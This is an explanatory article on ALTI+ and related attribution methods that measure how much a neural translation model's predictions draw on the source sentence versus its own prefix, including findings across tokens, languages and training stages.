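# ALTI+: measuring source and target contributions in neural machine translation

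## What is being measured, and why are attention weights not enough?

ALTI+ estimates which words a neural translation model relied on when it produced each word of a translation. The model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It predicts each token from the source sentence, which is the text to translate, and the target prefix, which is the part of the translation it has already written. ALTI+ gives every token in both of them a share of the next prediction. The source contribution is the sum of the source tokens' shares. A low value would mean that the model was mostly continuing its own text, which researchers usually blame for hallucinations, translations that read well but have little to do with the source.

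*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, EMNLP 2022) introduced ALTI+. Most earlier attempts to explain translation models had looked only at the source sentence. An exception was *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020), which compared source and prefix using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes a prediction's score backwards through the network to its inputs. ALTI+ instead follows information forwards, layer by layer. It extends ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), a method for encoder-only models that most of this section describes. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), a paper on models that combine images and text, discusses both ALTI and ALTI+ as prior work.

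### The model

A translation model assigns a probability to a whole translation y of a source sentence x by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

P(y | x) = ∏ₜ P(yₜ | y₀, …, yₜ₋₁, x), with t running from 1 to the length of the translation.

Each factor corresponds to one decoding step. The token y₀ is a special start marker, so the prefix is never empty. The formula shows what a prediction may depend on, but not how much it depends on each part.

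The network that computes these factors is a Transformer, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues presented in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Its encoder represents each token of the source sentence as a vector (512 numbers in the original base model) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (six in the original). Its decoder uses the target prefix and the encoder's output to produce the next token.

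Self-attention is the part of an encoder layer that moves information between positions. For each position, the network computes a query, a key and a value vector. It compares the query at position i with the key at every position j and turns the results into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. Position i then receives the weighted sum of the values. Several "heads" do this in parallel, each with its own learned matrices, and another matrix merges their outputs. A residual connection adds the attention block's input to its output, so position i keeps its earlier information along with the new. Layer normalization then subtracts the mean of the resulting vector's components, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Finally, a feed-forward network transforms each position separately, with its own residual connection and normalization.

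Unlike an encoder layer, a decoder layer masks its self-attention so that no position can draw on later ones, and it has a second attention block, cross-attention, after the self-attention. In cross-attention, the queries come from the decoder, and the keys and values come from the encoder's final output. The decoder gets information about the source sentence only through cross-attention.

### What the weights leave out

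Many studies have treated attention weights as measures of how much each input token matters to a prediction. The weights are convenient for this because they sum to one and the model already computes them.

An attention weight alone doesn't determine how much position j adds to position i, because the weight multiplies a transformed vector that may be long or short. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.05 adds a vector of length 0.04 to the sum, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.2. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) shows this effect in BERT, an encoder trained to fill in missing words. The marker that separates two passages gets very large weights, but the rank correlation between its weight and the length of its vector is −0.69. The two largely cancel, so the marker adds little to the head's output. *Attention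 Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2021) finds a similar problem in translation models, where cross-attention weights fall mainly on uninformative source tokens and so align words incorrectly.

Attention weights also leave out the residual connection. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured how much of a position's new vector comes from other positions rather than from itself. For BERT's base model, the figure is 97% based on attention weights alone. Accounting for vector lengths lowers it to 85%, adding the residual connection lowers it to 22%, and adding layer normalization lowers it to 19%. A typical layer therefore mostly preserves what is already at each position, which is nearly the opposite of what one would conclude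 from attention weights alone.

Attention weights also have a more theoretical problem. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that when a sequence is longer than the dimension of an attention head, infinitely many sets of weights produce exactly the same output. BERT's heads have 64 dimensions, so this matters more for long passages than for the single sentences of twenty or thirty tokens that translation models usually process.

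### Attention rollout

Even perfect attention weights would describe only one layer. By the fifth layer, the vector at position 3 is a blend of many tokens, so the attention weight on position 3 applies to the whole blend. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a simple remedy called attention rollout. It treats each token's vector in each layer as a node in a graph, connected to the nodes of the layer below by edges that carry the attention weights. To find how much of an input token reaches a higher node, rollout multiplies the weights along each path between them and adds up the results.

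Suppose there are two tokens and two layers. In the second layer, position 1 draws 0.8 from itself and 0.2 from position 2. In the first layer, position 1 drew 0.7 from token 1, and position 2 drew 0.4 from it. Token 1 then accounts for 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64 of the final vector at position 1. This is the rule for multiplying matrices, so the full calculation is a product of one matrix per layer. If every row of every matrix sums to one, so does every row of the product, and its entries can be read as shares.

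To account for the residual connection, Abnar and Zuidema used A = 0.5W + 0.5I, where W is the matrix of attention weights averaged over heads and I is the identity matrix. They compared raw attention weights and rollout with the effect of blanking out each token in a six-layer encoder trained to tell whether the next verb should be singular or plural. The rank correlation with that effect was 0.29 for raw weights in the top layer and 0.71 for rollout. They acknowledged making "many simplifying assumptions" and warned that rollout would be biased towards the first tokens in a decoder, where masking hides later ones.

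The most important assumption in that formula is the pair of one-half weights, which count attention and the residual connection equally, whatever the network actually does. For BERT, this implies that about 49% of each new vector comes from other positions, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues measured 19%. The error compounds across layers. If each layer keeps 51% of a token's vector from its own position, roughly 2% of the original is left after six layers by the direct route, compared with about 28% if each layer keeps 81%.

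### The ALTI layer contribution

ALTI keeps the matrix product and replaces what goes into it. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, started from an identity that Kobayashi and colleagues had derived. Write oᵢ for the vector that leaves the attention block at position i, after the residual connection and layer normalization. Then

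oᵢ = Σⱼ Tᵢ(xⱼ) + ε,

where xⱼ is the vector that enters the block at position j, Tᵢ(xⱼ) is the part of the output that comes from it, and ε collects the bias terms. For j ≠ i, Tᵢ(xⱼ) is the input vector after the value and output matrices, multiplied by the attention weight, summed over heads and rescaled by the normalization. For j = i it also includes the residual vector xᵢ. The residual connection therefore enters at its true size, with no need for a guess of one half.

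This split also works with layer normalization, even though the standard deviation depends on the whole sum. Once the network has run, the standard deviation is a fixed number, so dividing the sum by it is the same as dividing each term. Subtracting the mean is linear too. The identity is exact, but it treats the attention weights as fixed when they also depend on the inputs. It would therefore assign no contribution to a token that mattered only by drawing attention towards another token.

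How large a part of oᵢ is each Tᵢ(xⱼ)? Kobayashi and colleagues used its length. ALTI uses its distance from the output:

dᵢⱼ = ‖oᵢ − Tᵢ(xⱼ)‖₁

The subscript 1 marks the Manhattan norm, which adds up the absolute values of the components. The layer contribution of token j to token i is then

cᵢⱼ = max(0, ‖oᵢ‖₁ − dᵢⱼ) / Σₖ max(0, ‖oᵢ‖₁ − dᵢₖ).

The term ‖oᵢ‖₁ is the distance from the output to the zero vector. A part that adds nothing is exactly that far from the output, so it scores zero, as does any part farther away. The division makes the scores sum to one.

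Measuring each part's distance to the output gives different contributions from measuring its length. For example, let the output be (4, 2), the sum of (3, 1), (2, 0) and (−1, 1). The parts have Manhattan lengths of 4, 2 and 2, so by length the last two would count equally, even though (−1, 1) moves the first component away from the output. Their distances to the output are 2, 4 and 6. Subtracting these from the output's length of 6 gives 4, 2 and 0, so the layer contributions are two thirds, one third and zero. The rule also has the odd effect of penalizing overshooting, so a part that points in the same direction as the output but is twice as long scores zero.

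Ferrando and colleagues chose a distance because the direction of the transformed vectors Tᵢ(xⱼ) carries information that is lost if only their length is measured. Output vectors in Transformers tend to point in similar directions, while the transformed vectors spread out far more, especially in the early layers. They chose the Manhattan norm because a few components of these vectors are disproportionately large, and the Euclidean norm squares every component, which lets those few dominate the comparison.

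The experiments support the first choice, using distances instead of lengths, more strongly than the second, using the Manhattan norm instead of the Euclidean. On SST-2, where BERT classified film reviews as positive or negative, the researchers deleted the tokens each method ranked highest and measured how far the model's confidence fell (a larger fall is better). The average fall was 0.134 with Euclidean lengths, 0.300 with Euclidean distances and 0.317 with Manhattan distances, compared with 0.074 for plain attention rollout. The Manhattan norm helped more for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, where it raised the average from 0.230 to 0.269.

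Translation allows a different kind of check, against word alignments made by people. In the ALTI+ paper, Ferrando and colleagues used cross-attention to pair German words with English ones in 508 sentences and compared the pairs with these alignments. The error rate was 47.7 with attention weights, 41.4 with vector lengths and 38.8 with ALTI's layer contributions. This is encouraging, but a model need not use words the way a human aligner would pair them, and Ferrando and colleagues caution that a faithful explanation can differ from one a person would give.

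*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) criticizes ALTI for leaving out the feed-forward network, which comes after the attention block and holds most of an encoder's parameters. This network processes each position separately, so it cannot move information between tokens, but it can amplify or shrink what attention has just brought in. The paper's method, Value Zeroing, sets one token's value vector to zero and measures how much the output of the whole layer changes. On grammatical agreement tasks in BERT, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the effect of blanking out tokens, or 0.31 after fine-tuning. ALTI reached 0.17 and 0.19, and attention weights came out slightly below zero. On this test, ALTI is better than attention weights but still a weak guide to what the model needs.

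### How much the encoder mixes

With a matrix C of layer contributions for each layer, rollout does the rest. For an encoder of L layers,

C(encoder) = C(L) · C(L−1) · … · C(1),

and the entry in row i and column j is the share of source token j in the encoder's final vector at position i. The diagonal gives the share that each token keeps at its own position.

Ferrando and colleagues computed how much of each final encoder vector comes from the token at the same position, using two translation models and 1,000 German–English sentences. One was a six-layer model that they had trained on proceedings of the European Parliament. The other was the 418-million-parameter version of M2M, which covers 100 languages and has twelve encoder layers. The average share was 41% in the six-layer model and above 47% in M2M, although M2M's encoder has twice as many layers in which to mix information between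 tokens.

Brunner and colleagues had found that tokens in BERT contribute much less to their own positions. They took the gradient of each hidden vector with respect to each input token, which measures how strongly small changes in the token affect the vector, and converted the gradients into shares. A token's median share at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. Yet a linear map could still identify the original token at a position from its last-layer vector 93% of the time. ALTI's higher figures are more consistent with that result.

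They don't prove the gradient figures wrong, however, because the model, text and measure all differ. BERT was trained to fill in blanks rather than translate, its test passages averaged 58 tokens, and a gradient measures sensitivity rather than how much each term contributes to a sum. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) offers better support. It studied translation encoders by estimating mutual information, a statistical measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Ferrando and colleagues report that their layer-by-layer curves closely match those results.

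Even when a source token contributes 41% of the encoder's output at its own position, more than half of that output comes from other source tokens. When the decoder draws on the position of a German noun, it therefore also takes in a good deal of information from the surrounding words. ALTI+ has to use the encoder matrix to convert contributions from encoder positions into contributions from source tokens.

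## How does ALTI+ divide a prediction between source and prefix?

Rollout multiplies one matrix per layer. This works in an encoder because the positions that leave one layer are the positions that enter the next. It does not work for cross-attention. For a source sentence of m tokens and a prefix of n tokens, the cross-attention shares form a table with n rows and m columns, and multiplying these tables across layers gives no meaningful result. Each decoder layer also combines the cross-attention output with the output of the decoder's own self-attention, which arrives through the residual connection. Information about a source word can therefore enter at the bottom layer and travel up through the decoder, enter at the top layer, or do both, and ALTI+ has to add up all of these routes.

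### One decoder layer

The model predicts each new token from the decoder's final vector at the last prefix position. To trace that vector back, Ferrando and colleagues start with the decoder's self-attention, which they treat as ALTI treats an encoder layer. Each prefix position j up to the current one gets a share sⱼ of the self-attention output ỹˢ, and these shares sum to one.

Cross-attention needs one more term:

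ỹ = Σⱼ T(eⱼ) + T(ỹˢ) + ε

Here eⱼ is the encoder's output at position j, ỹˢ comes from the residual connection, and ε again collects the biases. The residual vector is a separate term because it belongs to no encoder position, whereas in self-attention it belongs to one of the positions in the sum. ALTI's distance rule assigns a share to each encoder position and a share r to the residual, and these shares sum to one.

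The residual's share r belongs to the prefix as a whole. ALTI+ divides it among the prefix tokens by multiplying it by their self-attention shares, so prefix position j gets r × sⱼ. If r is 0.4 and two prefix tokens have self-attention shares of 0.25 and 0.75, those tokens get 0.1 and 0.3.

ALTI+ then converts the encoder positions' shares into shares of source tokens by multiplying them by the encoder matrix, C(encoder). Decoder layer l now has two matrices. C_source(l) contains the source tokens' shares in each decoder position, and C_prefix(l) contains the prefix positions' shares. Each decoder position has one row in each matrix, and the two rows together sum to one.

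### Adding up the layers

Let R(l) be the matrix of source tokens' shares in the decoder's vectors after layer l. At the bottom, R(1) = C_source(1). For every higher layer,

R(l) = C_prefix(l) · R(l−1) + C_source(l).

The last term is the source contribution that cross-attention adds at layer l. The product is the source contribution already present in the decoder's vectors from lower layers. After the top layer, the row for the last prefix position contains each source token's share in the next prediction.

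The prefix calculation is simpler, because a path back to a prefix token must stay on the decoder's side in every layer. For a decoder of L layers,

R_prefix = C_prefix(L) · C_prefix(L−1) · … · C_prefix(1).

An invented example shows the whole calculation. It has two source tokens, two decoder layers and two prefix tokens: a, the start marker, and b, the first word of the translation. The encoder matrix is [[0.8, 0.2], [0.3, 0.7]], so encoder position 1 draws 0.8 from source token 1 and 0.2 from source token 2. The decoder layers have these shares:

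| Decoder position | Encoder position 1 | Encoder position 2 | Prefix a | Prefix b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, a | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Layer 1, b | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Layer 2, b | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Position a receives no contribution from b because masking hides later tokens. Layer 2 needs no row for a because the model makes the next prediction from position b.

The encoder matrix converts the contributions of encoder positions into contributions of source tokens. For position a in layer 1, source token 1 gets 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.43, and source token 2 gets 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.17. The same calculation gives 0.20 and 0.30 for b in layer 1, and 0.23 and 0.37 for b in layer 2.

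The recursion then combines the layers:

- Source token 1: 0.1 × 0.43 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.23 = 0.333
- Source token 2: 0.1 × 0.17 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.37 = 0.477
- Prefix token a: 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.10
- Prefix token b: 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

The source contributes 0.81 and the prefix the remaining 0.19. Layer 2 alone would have given the prefix 0.4, but ALTI+ assigns more than half of that to the source because the vectors at a and b already contained source information from layer 1.

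However, ALTI+ traces contributions only within the current decoding step. If the model wrote "Paris" because the source mentions Paris, and the next word depends on "Paris" in the prefix, ALTI+ counts that dependence towards the prefix.

### Why depth changes the numbers

If the residual in cross-attention keeps the same share r at every position and in every layer, each multiplication by C_prefix scales the prefix's total by r. After L layers, the prefix keeps r^L and the source has 1 − r^L. This calculation follows from the formulas and is not a finding of the ALTI+ paper.

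If the prefix contributes a share r = 0.84 at every decoder layer, it contributes 35% of the prediction in a six-layer decoder and 12% in a twelve-layer one. The source contribution would then be 65% in the six-layer model and 88% in the twelve-layer model, even though their layers divide contributions in the same way. The twelve-layer model would need an r of about 0.92 to match the six-layer figures.

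Actual residual shares vary by layer and position, so r^L is only a rough guide. Still, a source contribution of 65% is hard to interpret by itself, and a threshold for flagging hallucinations in one architecture may not work for another. Comparisons between tokens or sentences within one model are safer.

### The alignment test

In the ALTI+ paper's test on 508 sentence pairs, the cross-attention shares matched human word alignments better than attention weights or vector lengths did, with an error rate of 38.8 (zero is a perfect match). This is the average for five six-layer models trained from different random starting points, with a standard deviation of 1.3. Ferrando and colleagues took the shares from the fifth layer because earlier research had found that most of the aligning happens in the second-to-last layer. Adding the residual connection and layer normalization to the vector-length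 method raised its error rate by about one point, to 42.5.

The test covers only part of ALTI+, because it uses one layer's shares before ALTI+ multiplies them by the encoder matrix or combines them across layers. An alignment also depends only on how the source tokens rank against each other, so halving every source token's share and giving the difference to the prefix would leave the alignment unchanged. The error rate therefore can't show whether the split between source and prefix is right.

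Agreement with human alignments makes an explanation plausible to a person, but it does not show that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its output. For instance, a model needs the subject to choose between "has" and "have", but no aligner would pair the subject with the verb.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that attention weights in their translation models aligned words badly but largely explained the predictions, because the models used attention to uninformative source tokens to regulate how much they drew on source and prefix. The ALTI+ decomposition supports this account. The end-of-sentence marker gets large attention weights but contributes almost nothing itself. Ferrando and colleagues found that the more attention it gets, the larger the residual's share tends to be, with a high correlation in almost every layer.

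Deleting tokens tests faithfulness more directly, and the original ALTI did well on this test. When Ferrando and colleagues removed the tokens ALTI ranked highest from long film reviews, BERT's confidence fell by 0.308 on average, compared with 0.214 for the best gradient-based method. When they kept only the highest-ranked tokens, where a smaller fall is better, the average was 0.031 for ALTI and 0.052 for the gradient-based method.

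These tests used only classifiers, though, which take a single text and predict one of two labels, whereas a translation model takes two texts and predicts one of thousands of tokens. The ALTI+ paper reports no deletion test on translation, so these results support ALTI+ only by analogy.

### Feed-forward networks and the output layer

Like ALTI, ALTI+ leaves out the feed-forward networks, in the decoder as well as the encoder. Ferrando and colleagues tested a version of ALTI that included the layer normalization after the feed-forward network, but not the network itself, and the change had a negligible effect on the deletion results.

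*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* contains evidence that ALTI's scores for single layers are unreliable. Its experiments used sentences in which one cue word determines whether a missing word is singular or plural. For each layer of BERT, the researchers measured the score a method assigned to the cue word, and how easily a separate classifier could read singular or plural from that layer's vector for the missing word. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.65 for Value Zeroing, a method that covers the feed-forward network, and −0.01 for ALTI's layer contributions without rollout. This is a reason to be cautious about interpreting ALTI+'s shares for a single layer, as the alignment test does.

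ALTI+ also stops at the decoder's last vector. To make a prediction, the model multiplies this vector by an output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Since ALTI+ ignores these steps, its shares are the same for every candidate word and can't explain why the model chose "has" over "have". The shares are also never negative, so they can't show that a token made the chosen word less likely.

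Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, addressed this problem for decoder-only language models such as GPT-2, which have no encoder and no cross-attention. Their method, ALTI-Logit, relies on the fact that the final vector in these models is a sum: the starting vector, plus whatever each attention block and each feed-forward network has added. Apart from bias terms, the logit of a word w is therefore a sum too:

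logit(w) = x⁰ · U_w + Σₗ o(l) · U_w + Σₗ Σⱼ T(l)(xⱼ) · U_w

Here x⁰ is the starting vector, o(l) is the output of the feed-forward network in layer l, T(l)(xⱼ) is what attention in that layer contributes from position j, and U_w is the output matrix's column for w. Each term is the amount one component adds to or subtracts from the word's score.

By the middle layers, position j holds a mixture of tokens, so ALTI-Logit uses the ALTI matrix for the layers below to divide the position's contribution among the input tokens. In the paper's illustration, one position adds 10 to a word's logit and another adds 4. The token "upon" makes up half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's, so it contributes 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. Subtracting each token's contribution to "have" from its contribution to "has" then shows which tokens shifted the prediction towards "has".

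Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI-Logit on versions of GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM, mostly with sentences in which a known word determines the grammatical answer. ALTI-Logit ranked that word higher than gradient and deletion methods did. Tracing contributions back with ALTI helped most when the word was far from the prediction, as in many cases of subject–verb agreement.

ALTI-Logit counts what the feed-forward networks add to a logit but doesn't trace it back to input tokens. This gap matters because these networks affect grammatical choices. The same paper found one feed-forward component in GPT-2 that consistently favoured singular nouns over plural ones after "this" or "that".

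The researchers also applied the logit calculation to cross-attention in translation. On the same 508 sentence pairs, the error rate fell from 38.8 with the ALTI+ measure to 26.0 for the six-layer model, and from 36.4 to 27.3 for M2M. Part of the reason may be that the calculation measures which source word raised the score of the word in the human translation, even if the model would have chosen a different word. A gradient-based method also did better than the ALTI+ measure on the six-layer model, with an error rate of 36.4. The paper doesn't use logits to divide a translation model's predictions between source and prefix.

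### Comparisons with other methods

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared ALTI-Logit with two forms of LRP. The standard form treats attention weights as fixed, as ALTI does. A newer variant, AttnLRP, also passes credit back through the calculation of the weights, so it can credit a token whose only effect was to direct attention to other tokens. The test used about 29,000 examples of subject–verb agreement, and a method scored well if it ranked the verb's subject near the top (1 is perfect).

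The best-scoring method depended on the model. On the small version of GPT-2, ALTI-Logit scored 0.81, LRP 0.71 and AttnLRP 0.63. On the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, AttnLRP scored 0.81, ALTI-Logit 0.62 and LRP 0.53. The same methods came first on larger versions of both models. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal. They also found an error in the 2023 paper's agreement benchmark, which had treated the first subject in a sentence as the right answer even when the verb belonged to another subject. The error had made ALTI-Logit look worse than it was, with a score of about 0.60 on small GPT-2.

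Arras and colleagues excluded plain ALTI from their tests because methods like it typically don't explain a specific predicted token, and because earlier work had found it and similar methods inferior to those that decompose the logit. They also excluded the LRP variant that Voita and colleagues had applied to translation, citing numerical instability. Their results therefore don't show whether that variant or ALTI+ better divides a prediction between source and prefix.

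In March 2026, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues published *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, which ranked eight attribution methods by how much their output helped another model translate. They used each method to map how strongly each source token contributed to each target token in a trained "teacher" model. They then fed these maps into the attention of a smaller "student" model, both while training it from scratch and at test time. A more informative map should lead to better translations, which they scored with BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

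For German to English, with the translation model Marian-MT as the teacher, the student scored 25.8 without a map. Maps from attention weights and from Value Zeroing both raised this to 45.8 in the best setting, while the weakest gradient-based method reached 29.1. Random maps lowered the score to 23.0. Attention weights and Value Zeroing again scored highest when the student had to reproduce the teacher's own translation instead of a human one, which is closer to a test of faithfulness.

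Nourbakhsh and colleagues did not include ALTI+ among the eight methods they tested and mention it only as related work. Its rank is hard to guess from the other methods' results. Attention weights did very well here, although they had the highest error rate in the ALTI+ paper's alignment test and were slightly misleading about the effect of blanking out words in BERT. A map can also help the student for reasons other than faithfulness. The researchers computed each map from a finished translation, so it can reveal information about the words the student has to produce. The maps also link target tokens only to source tokens, so including ALTI+ would not have tested how it divides a prediction between source and prefix.

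## How does reliance on the source change across tokens, languages and training?

Voita and colleagues were the first to measure how a translation model divides its reliance between source and prefix. They used a version of LRP, which passes a score called "relevance" backwards through the model, starting with the logit of the word the model ranks highest. Under LRP's conservation principle, every neuron passes on as much relevance as it received, so the total stays the same. Their version divides a neuron's relevance among the inputs that raised its value, in proportion to how much each one added, and gives nothing to inputs that lowered it. If three inputs add 3, 1 and −2, they receive three quarters, one quarter and zero. At each decoder layer, some relevance passes through cross-attention into the encoder and on to the source tokens. The amounts that reach the source and the prefix add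 up to the original logit, so dividing each by the logit gives shares that sum to one.

These shares look like ALTI+'s but mean something slightly different. LRP explains the score of one particular word, and it passes through the feed-forward networks that ALTI+ skips. It also doesn't count the start marker, so the source contribution to the first word is 100% by definition, whereas ALTI+ gives the marker a share. Voita and colleagues ignored negative inputs partly because, when they tried counting them equally, the resulting maps did not look reasonable to them. In her talk *Neural Machine Translation Inside Out*, Voita says she cares less about the absolute values than about how they change, which is a sensible way to use either method.

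### From the first word to the last

The main experiments used a six-layer Transformer that Voita and colleagues had trained on one million English–French sentence pairs. The experiments averaged source and target contributions over 1,000 test pairs, all with 20 source tokens and 23 target tokens, so that positions were comparable across sentences.

The source contribution fell as the translation grew. Voita and colleagues explain that a longer prefix reduces the model's uncertainty about which source words to use next, while adding text that the next token must fit. Part of the decline may come simply from the prefix gaining a token at every step while the source stays the same length. If all tokens contributed equally, the source contribution in these sentences would fall from 95% at the second token to 48% at the last.

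That arithmetic can't explain why the source contribution dropped sharply when the model produced the end-of-sentence token. What the source did contribute there came from many tokens. Voita and colleagues measured this spread with entropy, which is low when a few tokens account for most of the source contribution. Entropy rose until about two thirds of the translation was complete, then fell, but was very high for the final punctuation mark and the end-of-sentence token. The model apparently needs a little information from all over the source to predict the end of a sentence.

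The model also relied on the source more when the prefix came from its own translation than when it came from a human one. Machine translations tend to have fewer rare words, simpler syntax and less reordering, so they may be easier to continue.

Voita and colleagues trained models on six amounts of data, from one million to 30 million sentence pairs. In general, the models trained on more data relied more on the source, and their source contributions were more concentrated on a few tokens.

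The training objective also affected reliance on the source. Translation models normally learn by predicting the next word of a human translation, so they never continue from their own mistakes during training. Minimum risk training instead scores whole translations the model generates. It raised the source contribution, as did a cruder method that replaced 10% of the prefix tokens with random ones during training. Replacing source tokens in the same way had no noticeable effect on the total source contribution when the model continued its own translations. These results fit the idea that a model relies on its prefix partly because the prefix was always correct in training.

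### The end-of-sentence token

Voita and colleagues also asked which source tokens matter most over a whole translation. At each step they divided each token's share by the total for the source, so that the early steps would not dominate because of their high source contributions. The source's end-of-sentence token scored well above every other token. The final punctuation mark and the last content word also scored high. The researchers guessed that these tokens help the model track how far it is from the end, or indicate the sentence's tone.

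Ferrando and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They found that attention to this token correlates with the residual's share in cross-attention, and took this as a sign that the model uses the token to skip the source. Attention weights must sum to one, so the model cannot attend to nothing. But the token's value vector has almost zero length, so putting the weight there has nearly the same effect.

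Both findings could be right. Ferrando and colleagues looked at cross-attention, where the end-of-sentence token is a position in the encoder's output. Voita and colleagues traced relevance through the encoder as well, back to the token in the original sentence. Other positions can take in information from that token in the encoder, and the decoder can then get it from them. The token could therefore contribute a great deal overall even if its own position in the encoder's output contributes almost nothing.

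The methods also treat attention weights differently. ALTI+ takes the weights as given, while Voita and colleagues passed relevance back through the softmax that produces them, which can credit a token for changing the weights. A token that stops the model from using the source could therefore score near zero under ALTI+ and high under their method.

The models also differed in language pair and training data. Running LRP and the full ALTI+ calculation on the same model would help to separate these explanations. If ALTI+ also gave the end-of-sentence token a large share once it included the encoder, mixing within the encoder would be the likely reason. If the share stayed near zero, the treatment of attention weights would be the main candidate.

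### One model, many languages

Ferrando and colleagues also applied ALTI+ to the multilingual model M2M, using FLORES-101, a collection of the same sentences in 101 languages. The dependencies it finds in single predictions make sense. When the model produces "Williams", for example, ALTI+ attributes part of the prediction to the preceding "Mr.", after which one would expect a surname.

M2M also needs a language tag, a special token that marks the output language. The tag's share stays fairly steady through the translation but dips at proper nouns. This too is plausible, since the model must use the right language at nearly every step, but many names are the same in both languages.

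The largest difference between languages was for Zulu and Xhosa, two related languages of southern Africa. The source contribution was much lower when M2M translated from English into either of them than when it translated from them into English. Both directions use the same network, so the number of layers can't explain the difference.

Scarce training data could explain the low source contribution when the model translates into Zulu or Xhosa, since the English–French models trained on less data also relied less on the source. If so, the scarcity probably acts through the decoder, which has had little training in producing Zulu or Xhosa. A shortage of sentence pairs alone would not explain why source contribution is so much lower in this direction, because each pair can be used to train both directions. A poorly trained encoder does not explain it either, because the encoder has to process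 Zulu when the model translates into English, where source contribution is higher.

The structure of the languages may also affect the source contribution. Zulu and Xhosa express in one word what English spreads over several, and a tokenizer may split such a word into many pieces. Once the model has generated the first piece, the later ones depend heavily on it, and ALTI+ counts that dependence towards the prefix. A low source contribution could therefore accompany a good translation, or it could mean that the model was hallucinating without using the English sentence. An average over many sentences does not distinguish these cases. Comparing only the first piece of each word would remove some of the effect of word structure.

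### Three stages of training

The 2022 ALTI+ paper analyses only finished models. The first results on how reliance on the source changes during training came from Voita and colleagues, who applied LRP to copies of their English–French model saved during training.

They found that as the model improved, the source contribution first fell, while the contributions became concentrated on fewer tokens. Most of the total change happened in this stage. In the second stage, the source contribution rose and the model began to draw on more of the sentence. In the third, the source contribution reversed slightly and settled. After about 20,000 training batches, the distribution of contributions was already very close to its final form. The early positions in the translation changed most, and by the end of the first stage the model also predicted them most accurately.

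Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2021), in *Language Modeling, Lexical Translation, Reordering*, found the same curve for English–Russian and English–German, and examined the translations that the models produced while their reliance on the source was falling. For the first 500 updates, the English–Russian model used only the ten most frequent target-language tokens. The translations began as repetitions of a common token and grew into common pairs, triples and longer stock phrases. Words related to the source appeared only after that.

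The researchers also scored the output with simple language models based on how often short word sequences occur. Early in training, the translations scored far higher than human ones because they consisted of common sequences. Between about 1,000 and 2,000 updates, the output looked more normal across two-word sequences than five-word ones, so it was fluent only over short stretches. Voita and colleagues concluded that the model learns to write the target language before it learns to connect it to the source.

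In the second stage, translation quality rose quickly. The English–Russian model already had a good BLEU score after 20,000 updates, a quarter of the way through training, and it gained only 0.4 points between 40,000 and 80,000 updates. The source contribution also barely changed in this period, but the translations kept shifting from nearly word-by-word towards the word order of the target language. For example, the phrase "axis configuration" in one English sentence can't keep its word order in Russian, and an early version of the model left out "configuration". A flat source contribution therefore doesn't mean that the model has stopped learning how to use the source.

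### Learning to translate speech

Alastruey, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2024), in *Unveiling the Role of Pretraining in Direct Speech Translation*, used ALTI+ to track models during training and reached a different conclusion about the first stage. They studied models that translate English speech directly into German text. Developers usually train the encoder of such a model on speech recognition first, then train the whole model on translation with a new decoder. The researchers compared a model trained this way with one trained from scratch, and also trained a text translation model on the transcripts. They measured the source contribution every 100 updates for the first 10,000, and every 1,000 after that.

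The text model went through the same three stages that LRP had shown, and its source contribution settled at about 65% after roughly 6,000 updates. LRP and ALTI+ calculate contributions in very different ways, so the fall and rise are unlikely to be an artefact of either method. But the match is in the shape of the curve, which is little evidence of whether 65% is the right figure.

The speech model with the pretrained encoder also settled near 65% after about 6,000 updates, but it skipped the first stage because its source contribution rose from the beginning. The speech model trained from scratch went through all three stages and settled at a lower level after about 30,000 updates. All three models had six decoder layers, so decoder depth does not affect the comparison. The two speech models also had the same training settings, so they are easier to compare with each other than with the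 text model.

Alastruey and colleagues argue that the first stage occurs because an untrained encoder produces nothing useful, so the model works without it until it improves. They think the stage has little to do with needing to learn the target language first. The encoder improves quickly for text but slowly for speech, where it must learn to recognise sounds as well as meaning. A pretrained encoder is useful from the start, which removes the delay. They also suspect that if the delay is too long, the model comes to rely so heavily on its prefix that it never fully recovers.

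The pretrained model is good evidence for this reading. Its decoder began with random weights and had to learn German, as the others did, yet the source contribution didn't fall. A model can evidently learn the target language without a period of relying less on the source.

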